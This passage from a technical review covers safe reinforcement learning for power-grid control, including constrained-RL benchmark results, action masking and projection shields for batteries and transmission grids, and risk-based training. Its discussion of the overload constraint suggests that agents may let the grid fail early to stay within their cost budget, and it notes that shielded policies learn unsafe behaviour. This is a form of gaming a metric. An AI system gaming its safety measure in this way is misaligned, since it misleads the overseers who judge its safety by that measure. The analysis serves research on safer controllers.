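The simulator disconnects a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps. The supply cost has a budget of zero, while the overload cost can accumulate up to a fixed limit over the episode. RL2Grid's list of training settings gives a budget of 50 for supply and zero for overloads, but these values are probably swapped. An episode ends at the first loss of supply, so its supply cost can never exceed 2, and a budget of 50 would have no effect.

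### PPO-Lagrangian on the smallest grid

Marchesini and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian only on RL2Grid's smallest grid, which has 14 buses and 20 lines. They gave the agent the 50 switching actions that had kept the grid running longest in simulations. This grid has scheduled maintenance but no random outages, so the constrained agents never faced a sudden failure.

Ordinary PPO kept the grid running for 74 percent of the month on average, while PPO-Lagrangian never learned to control it and often exceeded its constraint budgets. PPO-Lagrangian also overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents did. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the constraints made the whole task harder to learn.

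Ordinary PPO accounted for safety in this comparison because its reward included overloads and a fixed penalty for disconnected lines, which the constrained versions appear to leave out of theirs. The result therefore resembles that of PowerZooJax's twelve-device task, where agents with fixed penalties also did better than agents with a learned multiplier.

PPO-Lagrangian may also have needed more training. Every run stopped after 48 hours of computing, however many steps it had completed. PPO-Lagrangian needs extra computation because it learns to predict future safety cost as well as future reward. The test therefore doesn't show whether PPO-Lagrangian cannot learn the task or learns it slowly.

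The discount factor is another limitation, though it affected all the agents. Marchesini and colleagues set it to 0.9 per five-minute step, so an event one hour ahead has 28 percent of its full weight, and one six hours ahead about 0.05 percent. Although the episodes last a month, the agents had almost no reason at midday to prepare for the evening peak.

### Acting only when a line is nearly full

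A simple rule helped much more than the constraints. It lets the agent act only when at least one line reaches 95 percent of its capacity. On the 14-bus grid, the rule raised PPO's survival rate from 0.74 to 0.99. A second version also restores the grid's original layout, one substation at a time, once the lines are back below 95 percent, much as human operators do.

| Grid | Random outages | PPO alone | PPO acting only above 95% | PPO with layout restored |
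|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | No | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 118 buses | No | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 36 buses | Yes | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 buses, with batteries | Yes | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The 95 percent rule prevents the agent from making harmful changes in quiet hours. It also alters the training data, because the agent now makes decisions only when the grid is heavily loaded. In the worked example, ordinary days swamped the few that mattered, and the rule removes most of the ordinary steps. It can do this only because a line's loading rises before a problem occurs, whereas the reserve call in the worked example comes without warning.

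The rule controls when the agent acts but, unlike the simulation-based filters in some other designs, does not check whether an action is safe. It was not enough on the larger grids, where even the best version of PPO kept the grid running for less than a third of the month. Random outages cannot be the only reason, since PPO did just as badly on the 118-bus grid that has none.

### Several agents on the same grid

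Some of the same researchers later repeated the constrained test with several agents. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) divided the 14-bus grid among three agents, each controlling four to six substations. They compared multi-agent PPO with a single PPO agent that sees the whole grid. For the constrained versions, they set a budget of zero for the supply cost and 50 for the overload cost.

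The table gives the average survival rate on two years of test data. An operator that never acts scored 0.18, or about five days of a 28-day episode.

| Method | No constraint | Supply constraint | Overload constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent PPO | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Single-agent PPO | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Both methods did far worse with either constraint. Only multi-agent PPO with the supply constraint did as well as taking no action, and its policy was similar to taking no action. It tended to change the grid's layout once, which freed some line capacity, and then leave the grid alone. The other constrained agents made the grid fail sooner than it would have without them.

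Marchesini and colleagues nevertheless describe the constrained agents' safety costs as promising. For the supply constraint, this is hard to reconcile with the survival rates. An average survival rate of 0.19 means that at most 19 percent of episodes lasted the full month, so the grid failed in at least 81 percent. By the benchmark's definitions, each failed episode ended with unmet demand or a divided grid. That adds a safety cost of only 1 or 2, which looks close to the budget of zero on a chart.

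The supply cost is also a poor guide for learning. Unlike the survival bonus, the total cost does not show whether the policy is improving, because a failure on the first day costs the same as one on the 27th.

Under the overload constraint, an agent that cannot prevent overloads can stay within its cost budget by letting the grid fail early, because overloads stop adding to the cost when the episode ends. The survival bonus discourages this, but it matters less as the multiplier grows. The very short episodes under this constraint are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. QPLEX, a multi-agent algorithm with no constraint, also scored only 0.04.

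A designer could remove this incentive by counting every remaining step of the month as an overload. Dividing the cost by the number of steps completed would remove part of it.

The rule of acting only near the line limits no longer helped when there were several agents. With a threshold of 90 percent, survival during training was only about 20 percent, compared with 84 percent for multi-agent PPO without the rule. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule gave the agents too few chances to practise coordinated changes.

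None of these constrained tests included random outages. The multi-agent benchmark includes them on its 118-bus grid, where agents adjust power plants and batteries during week-long episodes. A single PPO agent reached a survival rate of 0.67 on that grid, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing, but it had no separate safety cost.

### Eight constrained algorithms on two scheduling tasks

PPO-Lagrangian is only one way to train with a cost budget. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2026) tested eight constrained algorithms on industrial planning problems, including two short power-system tasks.

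The first is unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power plants to run and how much each should produce. The agent schedules five generators hour by hour for one day. The main version ignores the network, so line limits do not apply.

In the grid-storage task, the agent runs three generators and three batteries on a small network for 24 hours. It chooses the generators' output, charges and discharges the batteries, and can cut off customers. It also sets the voltage angles, which determine how power flows along the lines. One of the three lines is switched off to reduce wildfire risk.

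The algorithms differ in how they use the safety cost:

- **Learned multiplier.** Three algorithms combine a multiplier like the one described earlier with different training methods. TRPO-Lagrangian limits how far each update can change the policy, a restriction called a trust region. SAC-Lagrangian and DDPG-Lagrangian reuse stored experience from earlier policies.
- **Trust region with a cost limit.** At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for the largest gain in reward among nearby policies whose predicted safety cost is within the budget. FOCOPS solves a similar problem with a cheaper approximation.
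- **Switching.** OnCRPO trains on the reward while the policy is within budget. When the policy exceeds the budget, it ignores the reward and trains only on reducing the safety cost.
- **PID control.** A plain multiplier responds to the total overspending so far. SAC-PID also responds to the current overspending and to how fast it is changing, as an industrial controller would. This can dampen the multiplier's swings.
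- **Adaptive penalty.** P3O adds a penalty for exceeding the budget and strengthens it while the violations continue.

Ramanujam and colleagues set the cost budget at 25 and tested each trained policy for 10 episodes. The rewards are negative because they are costs, so one closer to zero is better.

| Algorithm | Unit commitment: reward | Unit commitment: safety cost | Grid storage: reward | Grid storage: safety cost |
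|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −218,334 | 9.19 | −90,266 | 0.05 |
| FOCOPS | −220,312 | 0 | −126,974 | 0.03 |
| SAC-PID | −221,922 | 41.68 | −100,407 | 2,122 |
| CPO | −236,553 | 5.56 | −95,198 | 0.02 |
| OnCRPO | −236,989 | 8.55 | −90,590 | 0.05 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | −298,228 | 153.06 | −68,691 | 0.03 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | −337,153 | 108 | −118,704 | 120,440 |
| P3O | −556,101 | 0 | −111,255 | 0.02 |

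Nothing in the unit-commitment task is random, so an optimisation program can find the best possible schedule, which meets every constraint and earns a reward of −197,258. TRPO-Lagrangian's schedule cost 11 percent more and FOCOPS's cost 12 percent more. Both did much better than PPO-Lagrangian did on the 14-bus grid, but this problem is far smaller. P3O fully met its constraint budget, but its schedule cost nearly three times the optimum.

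No algorithm was reliably best. FOCOPS came second in unit commitment and last in grid storage. In a harder version of unit commitment with four buses and five lines, OnCRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both stayed within the budget, but OnCRPO scored −313,897 and TRPO-Lagrangian scored −553,465.

SAC-Lagrangian's result in grid storage is doubtful. In the results table, it has a better reward and a lower safety cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, yet Ramanujam and colleagues list both as algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both measures. The table or the list must be wrong.

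The safety costs follow a clearer pattern. The five algorithms that learn only from fresh data met the budget in both tasks and in the harder version of unit commitment. The three that reuse stored experience exceeded it every time, apart from the doubtful result. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that stored data, produced by older policies, give a misleading estimate of how often the current policy violates its constraints. But fresh data are not sufficient, since PPO-Lagrangian also uses them and still failed in RL2Grid.

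SafeOR-Gym includes no unconstrained agent, so its results show which algorithms met the budget but not whether any was safer than an agent trained on the reward alone.

### Costs in training and in testing

A multiplier responds to violations measured during training, so it offers little protection if the policy behaves differently afterward. In unit commitment, SAC-Lagrangian's safety cost in testing differed substantially from its cost at the end of training. The same happened in grid storage with both SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID. Ramanujam and colleagues again suggest that the stored data is the cause.

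Ramanujam and colleagues count a gap only if it is larger than both 100 units and 30 percent, so smaller differences could have gone unreported. For example, a policy whose cost rose from 20 in training to 110 in testing would not qualify, even though it would have gone from meeting the budget of 25 to spending more than four times that amount.

### Priced in the reward or limited by a budget

In SafeOR-Gym's unit-commitment task, the safety cost covers limits on how quickly generators can change their output and how soon they can start or stop again, plus line limits in the network version. It excludes unmet demand and missing reserve, so a safety cost near zero does not by itself show that the grid is reliable. The reward penalizes those shortfalls, alongside fuel and start-up costs.

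An algorithm can therefore meet its budget and still cut off customers. Suppose a single generator is producing 300 MW and can add at most 60 MW per hour, and demand rises to 400 MW. If the agent requests 360 MW, 40 MW of demand goes unserved and the safety cost is zero. If it requests 400 MW, the simulator reduces the request to 360 MW and the same 40 MW goes unserved, but the agent incurs a safety cost for requesting too much.

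The safety cost in this task measures how often the agent requests something impossible, while real harm is reflected only in the reward. The simulator corrects impossible requests before they take effect, so they do no damage on the simulated grid.

This may explain why P3O's schedule had no violations but cost about 359,000 more than the optimum. Unserved demand, missing reserve and wasted fuel could each account for the difference, but Ramanujam and colleagues do not publish a breakdown. FOCOPS missed the optimum by 12 percent, and the cause is uncertain for the same reason.

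There is a reasonable argument for this design. A generator cannot exceed its physical limits at any price, whereas serving the last megawatt-hour may cost more than it is worth to customers. The price of unmet demand then acts as the value of lost load, and if it is set correctly, the agent would balance the cost of supply against its value to customers. Ramanujam and colleagues say they price requirements that are not critical to safety, such as late deliveries, and constrain safety-critical or physical ones. By that standard, the unit commitment task classes unmet demand as not critical to safety, but another of their tasks, which plans new power plants and lines, treats it as a safety cost.

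The benchmarks do not agree on which requirements need a budget:

| Requirement | PowerZooJax transmission | RL2Grid, constrained | SafeOR-Gym unit commitment | SafeOR-Gym grid storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet demand | Neither | Safety cost, and ends the episode | Reward | Reward |
| Reserve shortfall | Safety cost | Not included | Reward | Not included |
| Line overloads | Safety cost | Reward and safety cost | Safety cost, network version only | Safety cost |
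| Limits on changing output | Enforced by simulator | Enforced by simulator | Safety cost, then corrected | Not included |

A policy with no violations in one benchmark could therefore have many in another, even if it ran the same grid in the same way.

SafeOR-Gym's measure of reserve is actually more realistic than PowerZooJax's. For each running generator, it counts the smaller of two amounts:

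reserve = min(maximum output − current output, largest possible increase in one hour)

If a 400 MW plant is producing 200 MW and can add only 60 MW in an hour, SafeOR-Gym counts 60 MW of reserve, while PowerZooJax would count all 200 MW of unused capacity. However, SafeOR-Gym includes the penalty for any reserve shortfall in the reward, where lower fuel costs can offset it.

Designers can both price unserved energy and record it separately, as RL2Grid does with overloads. The agent could still weigh the cost of an outage, and readers could see whether a good score came from cheap generation or from leaving customers without power.

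### Known outages and random failures

Neither of SafeOR-Gym's two power tasks contains a rare event. Demand is known in advance and no generator breaks down. The wildfire shutdown in the grid-storage task would be a stress event on a real grid, but here it follows a fixed schedule, so the agent can train on it in every episode.

Ramanujam and colleagues chose fixed conditions because existing algorithms already struggled with them. They tested random failures in only one task, scheduling maintenance for three industrial compressors. A compressor may fail on its expected date, one day early or two days early. Each date has a one-in-three chance, so these failures are far from rare. Most algorithms performed about as well as they had without the randomness, but OnCRPO's safety cost rose from 26 to 103.

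A truly rare event would be difficult for all eight algorithms, because they all rely on safety costs measured in training. For the battery in the worked example, most training batches contain no reserve call, so the measured safety cost is zero even if the agent sells its reserve every day. OnCRPO would classify the policy as safe and train on profit alone, and CPO would predict no violation to avoid. SAC-PID would raise its penalty sharply after a batch with a failure, but part of that increase would disappear after the next batch without one.

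## Shields for a battery and for a transmission grid

A shield checks each action against a rule or model that the designer supplies, so it can enforce a rare constraint even if the agent never encountered a failure in training. It does not need the measured violations that the eight SafeOR-Gym algorithms learn from. But the designer has to know in advance which actions are safe, including in an emergency.

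### Masking, projection and simulation

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes shields with a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the shield has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If the policy gives action a the probability π(a|s), the masked probability is:

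masked π(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, a′) π(a′|s)

The sum runs over all actions a′. Suppose a battery agent would discharge with probability 0.5, wait with probability 0.3 and charge with probability 0.2. If the mask forbids discharging, that probability falls to zero and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

Projection lets the agent request anything and then executes the nearest allowed action:

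executed action = the â that minimises distance(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

If the agent requests 2.5 MW of discharge and the shield allows at most 0.6 MW, the battery discharges at 0.6 MW. Masking suits a list of separate actions, while projection suits continuous quantities such as power. A simpler method replaces every rejected action with a fixed or random safe action. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a simulated pendulum and a small drone, replacement worked best on average across five learning algorithms.

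Forward simulation is a way to calculate φ. The shield tries the action in a model of the grid, written f, and looks at the result before anything happens on the grid itself. For power lines, the test is:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the largest line loading in f(s, a) is at most ρ, and 0 otherwise

A line's loading is its flow divided by its limit, and ρ is usually 1 or slightly less. If an action fails the test, the shield needs a fallback action, commonly "do nothing".

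### A battery with two protective layers

*Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) simulates a 2.5 MW, 10 MWh battery using New York market data. Every hour, a PPO agent chooses one of 21 power levels between full charging and full discharging. A mask blocks any choice that would take the state of charge outside 2 to 98 percent, exceed the reduced power limit of an aged battery, or change the power by more than 0.5 MW from one hour to the next. A projection layer then corrects any infeasible action the mask misses. A separate advice layer steers the agent away from trades whose forecast price difference would not cover an assumed wear cost of $10 per MWh.

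Chen and colleagues trained five policies, one per random seed, mainly on data from 2018 and 2019. They tested each on 20 two-week windows from February and March 2020, and on another 20 from April to June. In the second period, under New York's pandemic restrictions, the average daily price spread was 28 percent of its level in the training data. The researchers then switched layers off without retraining the policies. The table gives average profit per two-week window, with the advice layer on, and average counts per seed for the second period.

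| Protection | Profit, Feb–Mar | Profit, Apr–Jun | Infeasible requests | Ramp violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and projection | $30.59 | $18.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask only | $30.59 | $18.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection only | $29.58 | $17.28 | 2,259 | 0 |
| Neither | $27.46 | $14.31 | 2,257 | 23 |

Without the mask, about a third of the agents' 6,720 decisions were infeasible, and projection corrected all of them. When Chen and colleagues removed both layers, the number of infeasible decisions hardly changed, but only about 23 of them led to a ramp violation, meaning too large a change in power. Many of the others were probably decisions to discharge an empty battery or charge a full one, which the simulator's physics would prevent anyway. Traded energy stayed almost the same when projection replaced the mask, which fits this explanation.

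The two layers did not reduce profit. In the second period, the protected agents earned 26 percent more than the unprotected ones. Agents with masking earned slightly more than those with projection, perhaps because the two methods replace infeasible actions differently. With masking, the agent takes the feasible action it ranks highest. Projection instead picks the feasible action closest to the infeasible one the agent ranked highest, which may be a poor trade.

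These amounts of money are tiny, however. The battery traded 2.2 MWh in two weeks, less than a quarter of its capacity, and the standard deviation between seeds was $10.33 in the second period.

A conventional predictive controller earned more than the agent, with $36.77 in the first period and $22.94 in the second. It used the same forecast to plan the next 24 hours, carried out the first hour of the plan, then replanned. It also took less computing time per decision. The gap in the second period is smaller than the variation between seeds, but these results give no evidence that learning improved on planning.

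The assumed wear cost strongly affects the ranking. A predictive controller that ignored it traded 77 MWh per window in the second period and lost $686 after a $771 wear charge. Chen and colleagues say they have not validated this cost, and they do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

### Adding a reserve promise

The limits in this study bind in ordinary operation, and none of them prepares the battery for an emergency. If its owner also sold reserve, the shield would need a headroom constraint, in the form of a floor on stored energy:

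floor = minimum energy + promised power × duration / discharge efficiency

*Scarcity Pricing for State-of-Charge Management in Real-Time Markets Under Intra-Day Uncertainty* (2026) applies an equivalent condition to batteries in a market model. The energy stored above the minimum, multiplied by the discharge efficiency, must cover the promised reserve for its whole duration.

Suppose the owner of the 10 MWh battery promises 2 MW for two hours, and discharging loses 5 percent of the energy. With a minimum of 0.2 MWh, the floor is:

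0.2 + 2 × 2 / 0.95 ≈ 4.41 MWh

The state of charge must therefore stay above 44 percent. The agent can trade with about 5.4 MWh of the battery's capacity, down from 9.6 MWh without the promise.

The shield has to check how much energy will remain after the action. Over a step of length Δt, the highest allowed discharging power is:

discharge efficiency × (stored energy − floor) / Δt

With 5 MWh stored and a one-hour step, this limit is about 0.56 MW. Projection would reduce a 2.5 MW discharge request to 0.56 MW. A mask with power levels 0.25 MW apart would let the agent discharge at 0.25 or 0.5 MW, wait, or charge.

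This floor assumes that the battery stops its ordinary sales when a call comes. If it has to continue them, the stored energy must cover both the sales and the reserve. *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (2017) gives the example of a 36 MW battery that holds 3 MWh and must be able to sustain its reserve and scheduled output for an hour. If it promises 1 MW of reserve, it can sell only 2 MW of ordinary output in the next five minutes, although 3 MWh would be enough to run it at full power for those five minutes.

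The battery also needs spare power, so a 2.5 MW battery with 2 MW promised can sell at most 0.5 MW of ordinary output at the same time. Under the ramp limit in Chen and colleagues' simulator, a resting battery that can add only 0.5 MW each hour would not reach 2 MW until the fourth hour, after a two-hour call had ended. Real batteries can respond within seconds, so a designer who added reserve calls to this simulator would have to lift the ramp limit for those calls.

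### When to release the floor

A floor that stays in force during a call would stop the battery from delivering the energy it has saved. The shield therefore has to lower the floor as the battery delivers:

floor during a call = minimum energy + promised power × time remaining / discharge efficiency

The floor falls to 3.36 MWh half an hour into the two-hour call and to 0.2 MWh by the end. Only the operator's instruction or a measured fall in frequency should release it. If a high price could release the floor, the agent could sell its reserve in the most profitable hour and have nothing left for a call an hour later.

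After the call, the battery may be almost empty. If the floor returned immediately to 4.41 MWh, no action could satisfy it in the next step, so a strict mask would block every action. Recharging to the floor at full power, with a 5 percent charging loss, takes about 1 hour and 46 minutes. The designer needs a rule for this period, such as requiring the battery to charge until it reaches the floor.

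*Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage* (2026) describes a recovery rule for frequency services. When a call leaves stored energy below the required minimum, the provider must change its planned market position as soon as the rules permit to recover the energy, and the recovery volume adjusts the minimum in the meantime. A battery in recovery still cannot meet a second full call, so a simulator should record the shortfall even though the agent is following the rules.

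### A transmission grid after a line outage

A line outage can leave a shield with even fewer options than an empty battery does. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a simulation shield in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator. The agents trained on a 14-bus grid and then faced a forced line outage in 20 test episodes of at most 200 steps each.

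The first agent used ordinary PPO, and the second used PPO with a shield that simulated each action one step ahead. In the third, which was hierarchical, a high-level policy proposed a general change to the grid's layout, and a shielded lower layer carried it out.

| Agent | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| PPO with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
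| Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield roughly tripled how long the PPO agent kept the grid running. But peak loading still averaged 1.14, so at least one line typically exceeded its limit by 14 percent at some point.

The hierarchical agent did much better, but its shield blocked an action only about once every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. Malik does not report how the hierarchical agent performed without a shield after these outages, which would have settled the question.

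### When no safe action remains

A shield with a limit of 1 can still let lines reach a loading of 1.14, because the action it substitutes may also be unsafe. According to Malik's appendix, the shield replaces any action with a predicted loading above 0.98 with the do-nothing action, even if doing nothing would also exceed that threshold.

Suppose an outage has pushed one line to a loading of 1.10. The simulator predicts a peak loading of 1.12 if the agent does nothing, 1.03 if it disconnects line B, and 1.30 if it disconnects line C. The shield rejects both disconnections, so the loading rises to 1.12. A shield that instead chose the action with the lowest predicted loading would disconnect line B, giving the operator more time, although the overload would remain.

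A shield that looks only one step ahead can also detect danger too late. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that simple safety layers try to prevent violations in the next step without guaranteeing safety afterwards. An action can keep every line within its limit now and still lead to a state from which every later action causes an overload.

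The missing property is recoverability. Under Krasowski and colleagues' definition, the shield may accept an action only if every state the action could lead to is safe and has at least one verified action. If the system starts in such a state, then by induction, a safe action is available at every step of the episode.

A predictive shield puts this into practice by planning several steps ahead. For each proposed action a, it solves:

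minimise distance(a, a₀), subject to s₁, …, s_{L−1} being safe and s_L lying in M

Here a₀ is the first action of a plan with L steps, s₁ to s_L are the states the plan would produce, and M is a set of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The shield executes a₀. If it cannot find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the previous plan.

Even a plan like this covers a future outage only if the model includes it. To apply the N-1 rule, the shield would have to simulate each candidate action once with the grid intact and once with each line missing. Malik's 14-bus grid has 20 lines, and the 21 candidate actions are to do nothing or to disconnect one of those lines. Checking them all would take 21 × 21 = 441 simulations per step. Malik's shield does not run these checks, so it does not prepare the grid for an outage and can only respond after one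 happens.

### How far the transmission results can be trusted

Disconnecting a line usually shifts its power onto other lines, so Malik's agents had few ways to relieve an overload. They could not change the output of power plants, for instance, although the main text lists this among the available actions.

On a larger grid, every agent survived all 200 steps with or without a shield, so the test cannot show whether a shield prevents failures. The evidence on peak loading is mixed. Adding a shield to the hierarchical agent lowered its peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87. But the agent with neither a hierarchy nor a shield peaked at 0.88, almost as low, and adding a shield to it raised the peak to 0.91.

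The paper also contradicts itself. It gives the loading limit as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. The main text describes a search for the smallest corrective change, while the appendix describes the "do nothing" rule. Malik says he moved the agents to the larger grid without retraining, but he doesn't explain how a simple neural network built for 20 lines could handle 59. The tables report averages from a few dozen episodes at most, without error bars, and the text still contains a template instruction to replace the figures. The outage results are plausible but need repeating.

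*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) gives a more carefully reported test of simulating actions in Grid2Op. On a 14-bus grid, a controller that simulated every available action one step ahead and picked the best survived the full week of 2,017 steps. PPO survived 1,679 steps on average. This grid had no sudden attacks on its lines.

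Trying every action becomes slow on larger grids. With 66,978 possible actions on a 36-bus grid, the exhaustive controller needed 184 milliseconds per step on average. Dogoulis and Cordy therefore trained a neural network to predict the highest line loading after each action. Their agent acts only when a line is close to its limit, and keeps the 512 actions with the lowest predicted loading. It then adjusts the policy's score for each one:

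new score = policy score − (β / τ) × predicted loading

The constants β and τ control how much the prediction counts. This method is softer than masking because a risky action among the 512 becomes less likely but remains possible. On the 36-bus grid, it earned 95 percent of the exhaustive controller's reward and took less than 1 millisecond per step.

The hardest test used a 118-bus grid on which a simulated attacker could disconnect up to three lines at a time. PPO lasted 113 steps on average, the new method 435, and a controller that other researchers had built specifically for this grid 718. Even the best kept the grid running for only 36 percent of the week. Each average comes from just five test episodes, but the differences are large. They suggest that predicting the next step helps after sudden outages but is not nearly enough to keep the grid secure.

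### Preparing for the loss of the outside grid

Shields with hard guarantees are still unusual in power systems. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of such shields, six of them on power. One of the six, *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022), deals directly with a rare emergency, in which a small grid loses its connection to a larger network for a set number of hours. The small grid has solar panels or wind turbines, and batteries that must always hold enough energy to supply it for that long.

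The shield calculates which battery levels are safe, working backwards from the end of the possible outage, when any level within the normal limits is safe. One step earlier, a level is safe only if some allowed action leads from it to a safe level. The shield repeats this calculation until it reaches the present, then projects the agent's action so that the next battery level is safe.

For a single battery, with demand higher than local generation, the calculation reduces to a changing floor:

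earlier floor = later floor + (demand − generation) × Δt / discharge efficiency

Suppose the connection could fail for three hours, with shortfalls of 1, 2 and 1 MW. For the battery described earlier, the floor is 4.41 MWh at the start, 3.36 MWh before the second hour, 1.25 MWh before the third and 0.2 MWh at the end. The starting floor is the same as for the two-hour reserve promise, but the shield derives it from a forecast and can update it as conditions change.

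If the third hour instead had a solar surplus of 1 MW, the floor at the start would fall to 3.36 MWh. The surplus would arrive too late to help with the first two hours. It would also create a ceiling on the battery's charge, because the method assumes that the grid cannot switch off its renewable generators, so the battery needs room for the surplus when the third hour begins.

Eichelbeck and colleagues demonstrated the method on a residential grid with real measurements. Its guarantee depends on the forecast errors staying within known bounds, the outage lasting no longer than planned, and the batteries being large enough for it. The model also leaves out line losses.

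### Model errors in an emergency

A shield can approve a dangerous action if its model is wrong. The reserve floor of 4.41 MWh assumes a discharge efficiency of 95 percent. If extreme cold reduced the efficiency to 85 percent, the battery could deliver only 3.6 MWh of the promised 4 MWh and would run out after about 1 hour and 47 minutes. At that efficiency, the floor would have to be 4.91 MWh. At Hornsdale, a shield that used the registered droop setting would have approved every offer.

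Projection makes a battery especially sensitive to such errors. Krasowski and colleagues note that projection moves all rejected actions to the boundary of the safe set, so the agent visits that boundary unusually often. A battery run for profit may therefore spend many evenings exactly at its floor, with no margin for model error.

*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) describes a software tool that automatically builds projection shields from a model of the grid and the likely size of its errors. For example, if a user specifies that charging efficiency lies between 90 and 99 percent, the shield allows for the whole range. The shield also requires that the system can still reach a lasting safe state at the end of the planning period.

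They used a simulated house with a battery and a heat pump to show why such margins matter. The controller had to keep the temperature between 20 and 22 °C for 48 hours, using the previous day's outdoor temperature as a forecast. The weather was colder than forecast, and a controller without a margin failed after about 30 hours. Three versions with margins kept the house within its limits.

These were predictive controllers, not shielded learning agents, but they used the same kind of safety constraints. The margins may also have been unrealistically accurate. If a forecast comes without error bounds, CommonPower sets them from the difference between the forecast and the true value, which nobody knows in advance on a real grid. The tool does not yet cover emergencies such as a lost connection, but Eichelbeck and colleagues list contingency constraints as a planned extension.

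Wider margins keep more energy out of the market and still depend on an estimate of the worst case. Rare emergencies often fall outside the conditions a shield was designed for. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) warns that a shield keeps acting in such cases but no longer guarantees anything.

A perfect model would not guarantee safety either. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a shield with an exact simulator raised the share of safe episodes in all eight robot tests, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one test, the share rose from 40.4 to 63.4 percent, so more than a third of episodes remained unsafe.

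### What a policy learns behind a shield

A shield can prevent the training algorithm from penalizing an agent's mistakes. Suppose the battery holds 5 MWh and the shield limits its discharge to 0.56 MW. Requests for 1 MW and 2.5 MW then produce the same discharge and the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller request. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They write that when designers treat the shield as part of the environment, the agent in effect "learns an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment".

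Masking has a similar effect. An agent trained behind a mask never carries out forbidden actions, so its scores for them may be close to arbitrary. The design suggests that Chen and colleagues' battery agents were trained this way, which could explain why a third of the agents' requests were infeasible once the mask was removed.

A policy trained behind a shield can depend on it heavily. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained robots to reach their goals while a shield prevented collisions. When they removed the shield from a policy trained with SAC, the robots collided in 98 percent of episodes. The shield had hidden the consequences of unsafe actions and kept near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy had never learned how to handle them.

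The usual remedy is to charge the agent for each correction:

adjusted reward = reward − w × (requested action − executed action)²

With w = 1, the penalty in the battery example is 0.19 for requesting 1 MW and 3.76 for requesting 2.5 MW. This gives the agent a reason to request less, although the battery behaves the same either way. Eichelbeck and colleagues included a similar penalty in their 2022 reward, and Krasowski and colleagues found that penalising shield use improved training.

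Penalizing an agent for proposing unsafe actions does not always improve results. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments with one algorithm, the penalty clearly improved results for a pendulum and a drone, and slightly for a building's energy system. It made them slightly worse in a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles. A battery that earns most by discharging to its minimum allowed level may resemble that task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that the penalty cannot guarantee that a policy will always propose safe actions.

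Gadipudi and colleagues instead created artificial near-collision states, ran the shield on each, and trained the policy to imitate the shield's actions. When tested without a shield, policies that observed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, but policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7 to 8 percent of episodes in the most crowded setting. For a battery, a designer could similarly simulate reserve calls at many charge levels and train the agent on the correct responses, without waiting for real calls.

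A policy's dependence on its shield matters less if the shield always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without any information about safety can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind, if the same shield is used in training and operation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that learned to choose strategies their shield rarely had to correct.

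On a grid, the shield would then be as critical as any other protective equipment. A software update could disable it as easily as an update changed the droop setting at Hornsdale. Operators could monitor how often the shield intervenes, since a policy that needs correcting in a third of its decisions would be dangerous without it.

Even with a shield that never fails, the agent may not deliver the promised power during a reserve call. The shield lowers the charge floor for the call, which takes the battery to charge levels that the agent may never have encountered in training. The agent might then stop discharging early to save energy for the next price peak. A simple solution is to have a fixed rule control the battery instead of the agent during a call, delivering the promised power until the operator ends the call or the promised energy runs out.

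## Scoring and sampling the worst outcomes: two distribution-network studies

A designer who does not want to block actions can change how training treats rare losses. One option is to score the agent on its worst outcomes instead of its average. Another is to simulate far more emergencies than a real grid would have, then correct for the excess.

### Scoring the worst days

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes. Suppose the battery from the worked example sells its reserve every day, and its owner pays $5,000 for each failed call, which happens on 1 day in 500:

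- Over all 500 days, the mean loss is $10 a day.
- The worst 5 percent are 25 days, including the one with the failed call, so their average loss is $200.
- The worst 1 percent are 5 days, so their average loss is $1,000.

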